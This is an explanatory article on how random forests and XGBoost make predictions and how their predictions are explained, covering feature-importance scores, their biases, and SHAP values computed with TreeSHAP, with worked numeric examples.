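# Explaining XGBoost and Random Forest Classifiers on Tabular Data

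## How random forests and XGBoost reach a prediction

Banks, hospitals and insurers keep much of their data in tables, with one row for each person or event and one column, called a feature, for each thing recorded about it. A classifier is a program that learns from rows with known classes how to assign a class to other rows, for instance whether a loan applicant "will repay" or "will default". Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are two kinds of classifier that work well on such tables, and XGBoost is a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. Chen and Guestrin (2016), who introduced XGBoost, report that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published on the blog of the competition site Kaggle during 2015 used it.

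Random forests and XGBoost are both tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. Nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once, so researchers have developed post hoc explanation methods, which describe a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. These methods all work on the same kind of model, so it helps to see how an ensemble computes its output.

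### One tree

Suppose a lender has records of 80 past borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted, with two features for each: late payments in the past year, and income. A decision tree sorts the borrowers by testing one feature at a time. Its first test might be whether a borrower had two or more late payments. Of the 40 who had fewer, 10 defaulted; of the 40 who had two or more, 30 defaulted. A second test, on income, splits the latter group into 30 people earning under 40,000, of whom 27 defaulted, and 10 earning more, of whom 3 defaulted. The tree stops there, with three end points, called leaves, that have default rates of 25%, 90% and 30%. A new applicant follows the tests down to one leaf, whose default rate is the predicted probability that the applicant will default.

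To choose each test, the training algorithm tries the features and their possible cut points and keeps the split that leaves the two sides purest. A common measure of purity is the Gini impurity, which for two classes equals 2p(1−p), where p is the share of one class. All 80 borrowers together have an impurity of 0.5. After the split on late payments, each half has an impurity of 0.375, a drop of 0.125. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available at each step and does not check whether a worse first split would have led to a better tree.

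The path to the leaf explains every prediction from a tree this size, since that path is the whole calculation. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman, the statistician behind random forests and much of the earlier work on decision trees, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Ensembles are meant to predict better than single trees.

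### Random forests

In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew many trees independently and made them differ in two ways. First, each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, a set of rows drawn at random with replacement from the original data, so some rows appear several times and about a third are missing. Training on bootstrap samples and combining the results is called bagging. Second, at each split the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features. The trees grow to full size without pruning. Breiman's forest predicts the class that most trees predict. The Python library scikit-learn, whose forests are among the most common in practice, instead averages the trees' class probabilities (scikit-learn, *Ensembles*).

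A full-grown tree fits many accidents of its own sample. Different samples have different accidents, though, and averaging cancels part of them. Breiman put this into an upper bound on the forest's error rate:

$$PE^* \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}$$

Here s is the strength of the trees, the average margin by which the vote for the right class beats the vote for the most popular wrong class, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between trees. Breiman thought the bound was probably loose, but it is still a good guide to why choosing features at random helps. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, he varied the number of features available at each split from 1 to 50. Strength stopped rising at about four features, while correlation kept rising and the error gradually rose with it.

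Combining trees can greatly reduce error. On a German credit dataset, the individual trees had an average error of 33.3% and the forest 24.4%. On a letter-recognition task, the figures were 19.8% and 3.5%. The gap would probably be smaller for a single carefully grown tree, because the forest's trees are deliberately weakened by the random selection of rows and features.

### Boosting, and XGBoost's version of it

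Boosting builds the trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the sum of the earlier ones. The model is additive:

$$F(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)$$

Each f is a tree with a number in every leaf, and the ensemble's output for a row is the sum, F, of the numbers in the K leaves it reaches. For a classifier with two classes, F is on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1−p)), and the program converts it to a probability with p = 1/(1+e^(−F)). A sum of zero means a probability of 50%, and higher sums mean higher probabilities.

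To choose the next tree, XGBoost looks at how the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) would change if each row's current total moved a little. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* derives the method from two numbers per row, the first derivative g and the second derivative h of the loss. With the usual logistic loss these have a simple form: g = p − y, the current predicted probability minus the true label (1 for default, 0 for repayment), and h = p(1−p). So g is just the error that the earlier trees have left. Write G and H for the sums of g and h over the rows in a leaf. The best number to put in that leaf is −G/(H+λ), and the leaf's score is S = G²/(H+λ), which is higher the more of the remaining error the leaf can remove. The value of splitting a leaf into a left and a right part is the split gain:

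$$\text{Gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{\text{left}} + S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{old}}) - \gamma$$

The first two terms are the scores of the new leaves, and the third is the score of the old one. The constant λ shrinks leaf values towards zero, and γ is a fixed penalty for each additional leaf, so a split is not worth making if its gain before the penalty is less than γ.

Half of the 80 borrowers defaulted, so the model starts by predicting a 50% probability of default for everyone. This makes g −0.5 for a defaulter and +0.5 for someone who repaid, and h is 0.25 for all. For the 40 people with few late payments, G = 10 and H = 10; for the other 40, the late payers, G = −10 and H = 10. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the split on late payments has a gain of 100/11, or about 9.1, and a further split of the late payers on income would add about 4.5. If the tree stopped after the first split, its leaf values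 would be −0.91 for people with few late payments and +0.91 for late payers. XGBoost then multiplies these by a learning rate, 0.3 by default, to get −0.27 and +0.27. The predicted probability of default rises from 50% to 57% for late payers and falls to 43% for everyone else.

The actual default rates in those groups are 75% and 25%, so the first tree has moved the predictions only part of the way. This is deliberate, because small steps leave room for later trees. A defaulter with many late payments now has an error of 0.43, and a defaulter with few has an error of 0.57. The next tree can therefore improve the predictions more by correcting them for the people the first tree got wrong.

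According to XGBoost's tutorial, random forests and boosted trees are the same model, a collection of trees whose outputs are added up, and differ only in how they are trained. An explanation method that reads tree structures can therefore work for both. But their scales differ, because a scikit-learn forest averages probabilities while XGBoost adds log-odds. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a prediction of 50% by 12 percentage points but a prediction of 95% by only 2.

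### The settings

A handful of settings, fixed before training, determine how large and how varied the trees are.

| Setting | What it controls | scikit-learn forest, default | XGBoost, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Most tests on a path from top to leaf | No limit | 6 |
| Number of trees | Size of the ensemble | 100 | 100 |
| Learning rate | Share of each new tree's output that the model keeps | Does not apply | 0.3 |
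| Row subsampling | Which rows each tree trains on | A bootstrap sample | All rows |
| Feature subsampling | Which features compete for a split | Square root of the number of features, drawn anew at each split | All features |

The values in the forest column come from scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* page. Other packages use similar defaults, though *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* (Probst, Wright and Boulesteix, 2019) gives 500 or 1,000 trees as the typical default. The XGBoost values, including λ = 1 and γ = 0, come from XGBoost's parameter documentation, except for the number of trees, which KDnuggets' *Tuning XGBoost Hyperparameters* (2022) gives as 100.

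A random forest samples both rows and features at random, but XGBoost does neither by default. Its `subsample` setting controls row sampling. Three other settings control feature sampling per tree, per level of a tree and per split. Their effects multiply, so with 64 features and all three set to 0.5, XGBoost considers only 8 features at each split.

A tree's depth also limits which interactions it can represent. A tree of depth 1 tests a single feature, so a sum of such trees can only add up the separate effects of features. At depth 2, the effect of income can depend on late payments, as it does in the lender's tree, and a tree of depth h can represent interactions among up to h features. A lower learning rate requires more trees to fit the training data equally well, because each tree changes the prediction less.

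Few careful users should keep the default settings. Koster and Sigrist (2026), in *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting*, compared the defaults with six tuning methods on 59 datasets, 23 of which were classification tasks. The defaults gave accuracy 2.9% below the best method on average, and log loss, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, 22% worse. No small group of settings accounted for the difference. The experiments used the algorithm of LightGBM, another boosting library with different defaults, so the exact figures don't carry over to XGBoost. Koster and Sigrist also note that many applied studies still rely on defaults. A boosted model may therefore have been tuned or left at its defaults, and anyone explaining it has to check the settings before assuming anything about the trees.

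### Why nobody reads the whole ensemble

The lender's tree has three leaves, but an ensemble can have thousands. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* that 100 trees have at most 400 leaves at depth 2 and 3,200 at depth 5. At XGBoost's default depth of 6, the maximum is 6,400. Random forests can have many more, because their trees grow until the leaves are pure and so get bigger as the table gains rows.

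An ensemble is exactly equivalent to a long list of rules of the form "if these conditions all hold, add this number", with one rule for each leaf. Each row triggers one rule in every tree, so with 100 trees of depth 6, one applicant's prediction may depend on 600 tests. Income may appear in dozens of those tests at different cut points, raising the total in one tree and lowering it in the next. Because these contributions partly cancel, no single rule explains the final total.

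Looking at a typical tree does not help much either. Breiman simulated a problem with ten classes and 1,000 features, each carrying very little information. With ten random features available at each split, the individual trees were wrong 65% of the time on average, but the forest was wrong only 3.0% of the time. A reader could not have found what the forest had learned in any one of its trees. Breiman called a forest "impenetrable" as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go.

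### What an explanation may answer

People who ask for an explanation can want quite different things, and the lender's small tree is enough to separate them.

For a borrower with no late payments and an income of 60,000, the tree predicts a 25% chance of default, compared with the overall rate of 50%. People usually explain this difference with an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share. An attribution based only on the path assigns the whole difference to late payments, because the tree never tested this borrower's income. Other methods can give income a share, such as Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be revealed.

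A regulator or a doctor may care more about the model's overall behaviour. A description of that behaviour has to mention income, because income makes a great difference to the prediction for people with two or more late payments and none for the rest. Explanations of one prediction are called local, and explanations of the model's general behaviour are called global.

For this borrower, having fewer than two late payments guarantees a predicted default rate below 50% at any income. An income of 40,000 or more also guarantees it, whatever the payment record, because the leaves such a borrower can reach have default rates of 25% and 30%. Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore differ and both be correct, even when one relies on a feature that the borrower's path never tested.

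### Correlated features, rival models and stability

Features are correlated when the value of one tells you much about the value of another, as income and credit limit usually do. In Breiman's experiments on a diabetes dataset with eight features, a forest using only the second feature had an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all eight. The eighth feature ranked among the most important when Breiman measured each feature separately, but adding it to the second reduced the error only to 29.4%, because the two carried some of the same information. In a greedy search, two such features often have nearly equal gains at a split, and small chance differences in the rows then determine which one the tree uses.

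The same thing happens with whole models. Breiman noticed that a dataset often allows many different models with about the same lowest error, and named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe one crime in incompatible ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set formally. For a class of models 𝓕, a training loss L̂, the best model f̂ in the class and a small margin θ ≥ 0, it is

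$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

The size of the set depends on the margin and on the class of models, which might be all trees up to a certain depth or a much wider class. Models in the set may rely on different features, as *Can we Agree?* (2023) stresses. A faithful explanation of one model therefore may not describe the others. In each case, it is an open question how much the explanation reveals about the data rather than about the particular model that training produced.

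Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when something else does. Writers use the term for three kinds of change: retraining the model with a new random seed or a fresh sample of rows, changing its settings (say, from depth 4 to depth 6), and shifting the input slightly while the model stays the same. Stability under one kind of change is weak evidence of stability under another. A default XGBoost model draws no rows or features at random, so changing its seed tests very little, but a new sample of borrowers could still produce different trees. In the lender's tree, raising a late payer's income from 39,900 to 40,100 lowers the predicted risk from 90% to 30% and changes the reason for the prediction, without any retraining.

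## Importance scores read from the training splits

To choose a split, a tree algorithm computes how much each candidate would improve the fit. If the program adds up the improvements from the chosen splits for each feature, it can rank the features as soon as training ends. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, trace the idea to work by Breiman and others in 1984, so it predates random forests.

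The ranking takes almost no extra computation, and it needs no second model that might misrepresent the first. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026) add in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* that a forest's impurity scores pick up non-linear effects and interactions, which comparing each feature separately with the outcome would miss. For a single tree, the scores also add up to its total drop in impurity. The lender's tree lowers the Gini impurity of the 80 borrowers from 0.5 to 0.3075, a drop of 0.1925. The split on late payments contributes 0.125 and the split on income 0.0675, so late payments get about 65% of the credit.

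### Five scores and how to compute them

The simplest score is the split count, the number of splits in the whole ensemble that test a given feature. Total gain adds up the gains of those splits, and average gain divides the total by the split count. If T_k(j) is the set of splits in tree k that test feature j, then

$$\text{Total gain}_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{t \in T_k(j)} \text{Gain}(t), \qquad \text{Average gain}_j = \frac{\text{Total gain}_j}{\text{Split count}_j}$$

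XGBoost's names for these are confusing: `weight` is the split count, `total_gain` is the total, and plain `gain` is the average.

Random forests use the mean decrease in impurity, also known as Gini importance. It weights each split's drop in impurity, ΔI(t), by the share of the n training rows that reach the split, and averages over the K trees:

$$\text{MDI}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{t \in T_k(j)} \frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta I(t)$$

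Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced along with random forests in 2001, ignores the splits and looks at the errors. The program shuffles one column of the table, so that each row gets some other row's value for that feature, and runs the trained model again. The score is the average rise in the loss L:

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

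Here x_i^{π,j} is row i after feature j is shuffled across rows. Breiman tested each tree on the rows its bootstrap sample left out, so a forest needs no separate test data for this. The method requires extra predictions but no retraining.

These scores can rank the same model's features quite differently. Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Path-Dependent Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a tutorial for a Python explanation library, compares three of them on an XGBoost model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. By split count, all the continuous features rank above all the categorical ones, because trees can split on age at many values but can divide people by sex only once. Marital status appears in only 151 splits, yet it ranks first by total and average gain. Split count is the hardest score to defend, because it counts a split that barely helps the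 same as one that greatly changes the predictions.

### A score that falls when the feature matters more

A more serious problem is that a feature's gain can fall when the model relies on it more. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows this with two small trees that predict a number from fever and cough, and the 2018 paper uses the same pair. Model A tests fever first and outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B tests cough first and adds 10 to Model A's output for any patient with a cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, both trees fit the data exactly, and gain is the drop in mean squared error.

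The average output in Model A is 20. Predicting 20 for everyone gives squared errors of 400, 400, 400 and 3,600, which average 1,200. After the split on fever, patients without fever all have an output of 0, so their error is 0. Those with fever have outputs of 0 and 80, which average 40 and give a mean squared error of 1,600. The overall error is now 800, so the fever split has a gain of 400. The split on cough removes the remaining 800.

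In Model B the average output is 25 and the starting error is 1,425. After the split on cough, the error is zero for patients without a cough. Patients with a cough have outputs of 10 and 90, which average 50 and again give an error of 1,600. The overall error is now 800, so the gain is 625 for the split on cough and 800 for the split on fever that follows.

| Score | Model A: fever | Model A: cough | Model B: fever | Model B: cough |
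|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |

Cough matters more in Model B than in Model A, but its gain falls from 800 to 625. In Model B, cough also scores below fever, although changing cough moves the output by 10 or 90 and changing fever moves it by 0 or 80. Lundberg and colleagues report the same two reversals and call such scores inconsistent. A score is consistent if changing a model so that a feature has more impact never lowers that feature's score. They argue that without consistency, a higher score does not guarantee that one feature matters more than another. Split count produces the same reversals because each tree splits once on its first feature and twice on its second. Permutation importance and SHAP values both rank the features correctly here.

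Model A treats fever and cough exactly alike, but cough scores twice as much because the effect of having both symptoms goes to whichever feature the tree tests second. If Model B had kept fever at the root, cough would have gained 1,025 and its score would have risen as it should. Averaging over both orders gives fever and cough 600 each in Model A, and 600 and 825 in Model B, so cough's score again rises correctly. A forest that draws one feature at random for each split would roughly average over both orders, so the example is weaker evidence against such forests than against boosted trees that always take the best split. Most forests let several features compete for each split, so the example does not show that forests in general avoid the problem.

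### Features with many values

Impurity scores also favour features with many possible splits. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated tables of 120 rows with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, which had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment the outcome was a coin flip unrelated to any feature, so all five should have scored the same. Over 1,000 runs, the average Gini importance was clearly higher for the continuous feature and for those with many categories.

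In the second experiment, only the two-category feature carried information. At the strongest setting, the chance of a positive outcome was 30% in one category and 70% in the other, yet Gini importance failed to single out that feature. Permutation importance did better on average, but its values for the useless features with many categories varied so much between runs that one of them could rank first. The standard forest's permutation importance ranked the informative feature first in 93% of runs at the strongest setting but in only 19% at the weakest, where the chances were 45% and 55%. Picking one of the five features at random would succeed 20% of the time.

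Strobl and colleagues found two causes. First, a feature with two categories allows one split, one with four allows seven, and the number roughly doubles with each further category. The more splits the algorithm tries, the more likely one is to look good by chance. Second, bootstrap sampling repeats some rows and leaves others out, which exaggerates chance associations, especially for features with many categories. They proposed `cforest`, which draws rows without replacement and chooses the feature for each split with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. It found the informative feature in 99% of runs at the strongest setting and 37% at the weakest.

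The fault lay partly in the standard forest itself, which did split on the useless features. As a result, its error was 40%, compared with 34% for `cforest` and 30% for the best possible classifier. The impurity score accurately reflected what the forest had done in training, but it was a poor guide to which features would help with new cases. Later methods that use the same trees can inherit the problem. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) notes that the bias also affects other tree-based models and relevance estimates based on SHAP values.

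In *Just add noise*, Li and Melikechi (2026) proved part of what the simulations suggested. If no feature affects the outcome, the chance that a tree's first split uses a continuous feature rather than a categorical one tends to 100% as the table grows. The bias persists when the features do matter. Suppose the outcome is the sum of a continuous feature, a yes/no feature and random noise, each with the same variance. The two features should get equal scores, but in fully grown trees the continuous one gets two thirds of the importance. A tree can split on the yes/no feature only once along any path, so all the later splits, which only fit the noise, add to the continuous feature's score.

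The proposed fix adds a tiny random number, at most 0.0001 either way, to every categorical value before training, so that each feature offers the same number of split points. In simulations with 200 rows and 50 features, 10 of them relevant, a relevant feature outscored an irrelevant one 80% of the time in an ordinary forest and 94% of the time after this change. In data on 306 bladder cancer patients, cancer stage, a known predictor of survival, rose from a median rank of 36 among 425 features to first place. Prediction error hardly changed on 51 other datasets. The method spreads the credit for noise evenly across features rather than removing it, so it corrects the ranking more than the sizes of the scores.

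XGBoost seems to need the added noise less. In the same simulations, its ranking was right 86% of the time without the noise and 84% with it. Li and Melikechi also added a copy of each of the 20 features to a German credit dataset, shuffled to make it useless, and ran a selection procedure designed to keep false picks to about 10%. The procedure chose an average of 6.7 useless copies using a standard forest's scores and 0.5 using XGBoost's. With the added noise, it chose none for either model.

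Other fixes do not change the data. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, describe a corrected Gini importance that takes almost no longer to compute than the ordinary version, while `cforest` runs tests at every split and becomes very slow on wide tables. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes intervals in place of single scores and penalizes features whose importance is unstable. This lowers the scores of useless features with many values, though the paper does not claim to remove the bias completely.

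### Shuffling correlated features

Permutation importance can also mislead, because shuffling a column can create impossible rows. If a table records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the model's errors on these rows count toward the score. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, built a test with ten features whose correct ranking was known. The outcome was a weighted sum in which the first five features all had weight 1, and the strongest of the others had weights of 1.2 and 1.5. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for a random forest trained on 2,000 rows. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked both above the other three features with weight 1, and often above the feature with weight 1.2.

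When two features rise and fall together, the training data contain almost no rows in which one is high and the other low. Shuffling one of the features creates many such rows, so the forest has to extrapolate. The leaves that cover this empty region took their values from the nearest training rows, at one end of the data or the other, so the prediction can move far from the original. As a result, a feature with no effect on the outcome can get a high importance score if it is correlated with one that has an effect.

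How much unrestricted shuffling distorts importance scores depends on the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, compared three models of Boston house prices. Restricting the shuffling to plausible values cut one zoning feature's score from about 220 to 0.72 in a linear regression with interactions, but changed the random forest's scores far less. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot produce the absurd prices that the regression gave on impossible rows.

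Some fixes for permutation importance keep the model and change how the feature is shuffled. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed conditional permutation, in which a feature's new values have to be consistent with the values of the other features. Other fixes train a second model without the feature, or with a shuffled copy of it, and compare the two models' errors. Hooker and Mentch found that these methods ranked the features in the same order in their simulation. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling and quite unimportant after retraining.

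The repairs also change what the scores measure. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional scores for the ten-feature test. Raising the correlation to 0.9 cuts the score of each of the first two features from 0.17 to 0.03, although their weights in the formula stay the same. A conditional score measures what a feature adds once the others are known, and a feature with a near-copy in the table adds little. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) aim to undo this effect in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*. They remove all the features correlated with the one being studied, then retrain with and without it. In data on wheat kernels, compactness had scored almost zero because it is calculated from area and perimeter, which were also in the table. It got a small positive score once the correlated features were removed.

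Not everyone regards the higher scores of correlated features as an error. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* suggests that they can be useful in genetics, where a cluster of correlated markers with high scores may help locate the variant responsible for a disease. The same study found that ordinary, unscaled permutation importance is not biased towards correlated features when none of the features is associated with the outcome.

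### Where the scores still earn their place

The obvious use for these scores is screening. A researcher with thousands of features and no idea which ones matter needs a quick ranking, and a few misplaced features do little harm if a later step checks them. Recursive feature elimination, for example, drops the lowest-scoring features, retrains and repeats. Porvatov and colleagues also list the selection method Boruta and GENIE3, which infers gene networks, among the tools that rely on forest scores. They consider SHAP values computationally demanding on very wide tables. For a forest on mixed data, the corrected impurity scores take so little computation that there is little reason to use the original ones.

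The scores can also help to check a model. If an account number ranks near the top, the trees have probably been fitting noise in the training rows, and the same bias that distorts the ranking makes this easy to spot. Also computing permutation importance on new rows then helps to show whether the feature is useful for prediction outside the training data.

These scores don't explain a decision about one person. In the lender's tree, income has a single score of 0.0675 for the whole table, whether or not it affects a given borrower's prediction. An applicant who wants to know why the lender refused the loan needs a score computed for their own case.

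## Shapley values computed from the trees

Shapley values score each feature's contribution to a model's output for one person. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a model explanation, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output. Researchers call the resulting scores SHAP values, and the TreeSHAP algorithm computes them quickly enough to be useful for tree ensembles.

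### Dividing one prediction

Let N be the set of all M features, and let f_x(S) be the output to expect for row x when only the features in the set S have known values. The SHAP value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in expected output when the value of feature i becomes known once the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore averages this change over all feature orderings.

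The fever and cough trees show the arithmetic. Model A outputs 80 only when both symptoms are present, and Model B adds 10 for a cough. For a patient who has both, the expected outputs are:

| Known symptoms | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 25 |
| Fever only | 40 | 45 |
| Cough only | 40 | 50 |
| Fever and cough | 80 | 90 |

In Model A, fever raises the expected output by 20 if it comes first and by 40 if it comes after cough, so its value is the average, 30. Cough's value is also 30, by the same calculation. In Model B, fever again adds 20 or 40, so its value is still 30, while cough adds 25 or 45, so its value is 35. The values add up to 60 in Model A and 65 in Model B, which is the difference between the prediction and the base value (20 in Model A, 25 in Model B). Model B adds 10 points for a cough, but cough's value rises by only 5 because half of all patients have a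 cough, which raises the base value by 5.

So cough's SHAP value goes up when cough matters more, whereas its gain goes down. An older local method, described by Ando Saabas in 2014, has the same fault as gain. It follows the row down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature just tested. In Model A it gives 40 to cough and 20 to fever. In Model B, where cough matters more, it gives 25 to cough and 40 to fever. This happens because the method considers only the order in which the tree tests the features.

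Lundberg and colleagues justify SHAP values by three properties. Local accuracy means the attributions add up to the output they explain. Missingness means a feature with no known value gets an attribution of zero. The third is consistency, which gain and split count lack. Among methods that divide a prediction into a sum of one number per feature, only the Shapley formula has all three properties.

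They also asked 34 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to divide the 60 points of Model A between fever and cough. An equal split was the most common answer. Fewer people favoured fever, which the tree tests first, and fewer still favoured cough, as the Saabas method does. This is modest support, and Model B would have been a harder test, because the two symptoms are interchangeable in Model A and someone with no theory would also choose an equal split.

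The uniqueness result determines the Shapley formula but not f_x(S), the output to expect when only the features in S are known. Most disputes about TreeSHAP are about how to define that output.

### How TreeSHAP works

A tree cannot test a feature whose value is unknown. The original version of TreeSHAP instead sends the row down both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. The tree already stores these counts, so the method needs no other data.

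In the lender's tree, a borrower with no late payments and an income of 60,000 has a predicted default rate of 25%, against a base value of 50%. If only income is known, half the weight goes to the leaf for few late payments, at 25%, and half goes to the late payers' side, where an income of 60,000 leads to the leaf at 30%. The expected output is therefore 27.5%. If only late payments are known, it is 25%. The Shapley formula then gives late payments −13.75 percentage points and income −11.25.

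Doing this for every subset of features is impractical on a real table. With M features there are 2^M subsets, and each requires visiting up to L leaves in each of T trees, so the running time is O(TL2^M). Thirty features produce more than a billion subsets.

TreeSHAP avoids the list of subsets by working leaf by leaf. For a given leaf, each feature j on the path from the top has two numbers. The first, z_j, is the share of training rows that pass the path's tests on j, and it applies when j is unknown. The second, o_j, applies when j is known, and is 1 if the row passes all those tests and 0 if it fails any. If the leaf's value is v, its contribution to the expected output for a subset S is

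$$v \prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{j \notin S} z_j$$

Only features on the path appear in the products. A leaf at depth 6 therefore involves at most 6 features, however many columns the table has.

A subset's Shapley weight depends on its size, not on which features it contains, so the algorithm keeps one total for each possible number of known features and updates these totals as it moves down the tree. When a path tests a new feature, a step called EXTEND splits every subset counted so far into one with the feature, multiplied by o, and one without it, multiplied by z. When a path tests the same feature again, a step called UNWIND first removes the feature's earlier entry so that the feature counts only once.

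At the leaf, the algorithm unwinds each feature in turn to get W_i, the average share of the row's weight that reaches the leaf through the other features, taken over all orders. It then adds W_i(o_i − z_i)v to the value of feature i. In Model A, only the leaf worth 80 matters. The patient passes both tests, so o is 1 for each symptom, and z is ½ for each. For fever, W is the average of ½ (cough unknown) and 1 (cough known), which is ¾. Fever's value is therefore ¾ × ½ × 80 = 30, as before.

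The list has at most D + 1 entries for a tree of depth D, so unwinding one feature takes about D steps. A leaf has up to D features to unwind, which makes about D² steps per leaf. Each tree can be handled separately, because the Shapley value of a sum of trees is the sum of their Shapley values, so the whole ensemble takes O(TLD²) steps. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 on 100 features, this is on the order of 100 million steps, while the direct method would need about 10^36. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction of an XGBoost model of that size in 0.08 seconds.

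For a boosted classifier, the values are in log-odds, like the trees' outputs, and not in percentage points.

### Faster versions

The D² factor hardly matters for shallow boosted trees, but it does for random forests, whose trees grow without a depth limit, and for applications that explain millions of rows. An early speed-up, FastTreeSHAP v2, reduced the running time per row to TLD by preparing a table beforehand, but the table grows with 2^D, which rules out deep trees. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) achieved the same running time without the table by writing each leaf's list of totals as a polynomial and reusing calculations for leaves that share part of a path. The algorithm is prone to rounding error, and *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes an earlier version that was even less stable.

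The newest methods remove almost all of the dependence on depth. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses the fact that the Shapley value of feature i equals its expected effect when each other feature is known with probability p, averaged over all p from 0 to 1. For fever in Model A, the effect is 20 when cough is unknown and 40 when it is known, so the expected effect is 20 + 20p, which averages to 30.

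For a real tree, the effect is a higher-degree polynomial in p. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard technique for integrals, finds the average exactly from the polynomial's values at a few chosen points. Eight points are enough for paths with up to 16 different features. Wettenstein and colleagues found that on longer paths, the error from eight points was smaller than ordinary rounding error. For single features, their calculation is algebraically the same as one in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, and they extend it to interactions of any order.

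They timed the method on 1,000 rows for each of 12 XGBoost models. On an ordinary processor, it was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. The gains are concentrated in deep models. At XGBoost's default depth of 6, TreeSHAP already took less than 0.05 seconds for all 1,000 rows, so few users would notice the difference. With 1,000 trees of up to 52 levels, the time fell from 8.3 seconds with TreeSHAP to 0.8.

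Accuracy may be the better reason to switch. TreeSHAP became unstable in trees deeper than 32 levels, and its values no longer added up to the prediction. XGBoost's maintainers have merged the CPU version for the release after 3.2.0, and the Python package `shap` calls XGBoost's code when it explains an XGBoost model. This won't help forests trained in scikit-learn, which often have the deepest trees.

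Another paper from the same month, *QuadraSHAP* (2026), reports that its method is 15 to 30 times as fast as the `shap` package on ensembles up to 100 levels deep, and 2 to 4 times as fast as Linear TreeShap. All these algorithms are meant to compute the same values as TreeSHAP. They differ from it in speed and rounding error, so objections to the values themselves still apply.

### Interactions between features

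In Model A, neither symptom alone produces any output above zero, so much of the credit belongs to the combination. SHAP values split it between the two features and hide it. Lundberg and colleagues therefore define SHAP interaction values, which separate the effect of a pair of features from the effect of each alone:

$$\Phi_{i,j} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(M-s-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\nabla(S)$$

S runs over the sets of features that contain neither i nor j, and s is the number of features in S. ∇(S) is the change in expected output when i and j both become known, minus the changes that i and j would each make alone.

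For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, knowing both raises the expected output by 60 and knowing either one alone raises it by 20, so ∇ is 60 − 20 − 20 = 20. The formula gives half to each feature, so each has an interaction value of 10 and a main effect of 30 − 10 = 20. In Model B, ∇ is again 20 and fever's main effect is still 20, but cough's is 25. The breakdown correctly shows that Model B differs from Model A by adding an amount for cough that doesn't depend on fever.

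The original method for computing pairwise interactions runs TreeSHAP twice for each feature, once with that feature fixed as known and once as unknown, which multiplies the running time by M. A recent method from Wettenstein and colleagues was 3.8 to 58 times as fast on a CPU, though on a GPU the older method was faster for three of their models.

### From single predictions to a whole population

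A feature's global score is usually its mean absolute SHAP value over all rows. Over the four kinds of patient, fever and cough both score 20 in Model A, while in Model B fever scores 20 and cough scores 25.

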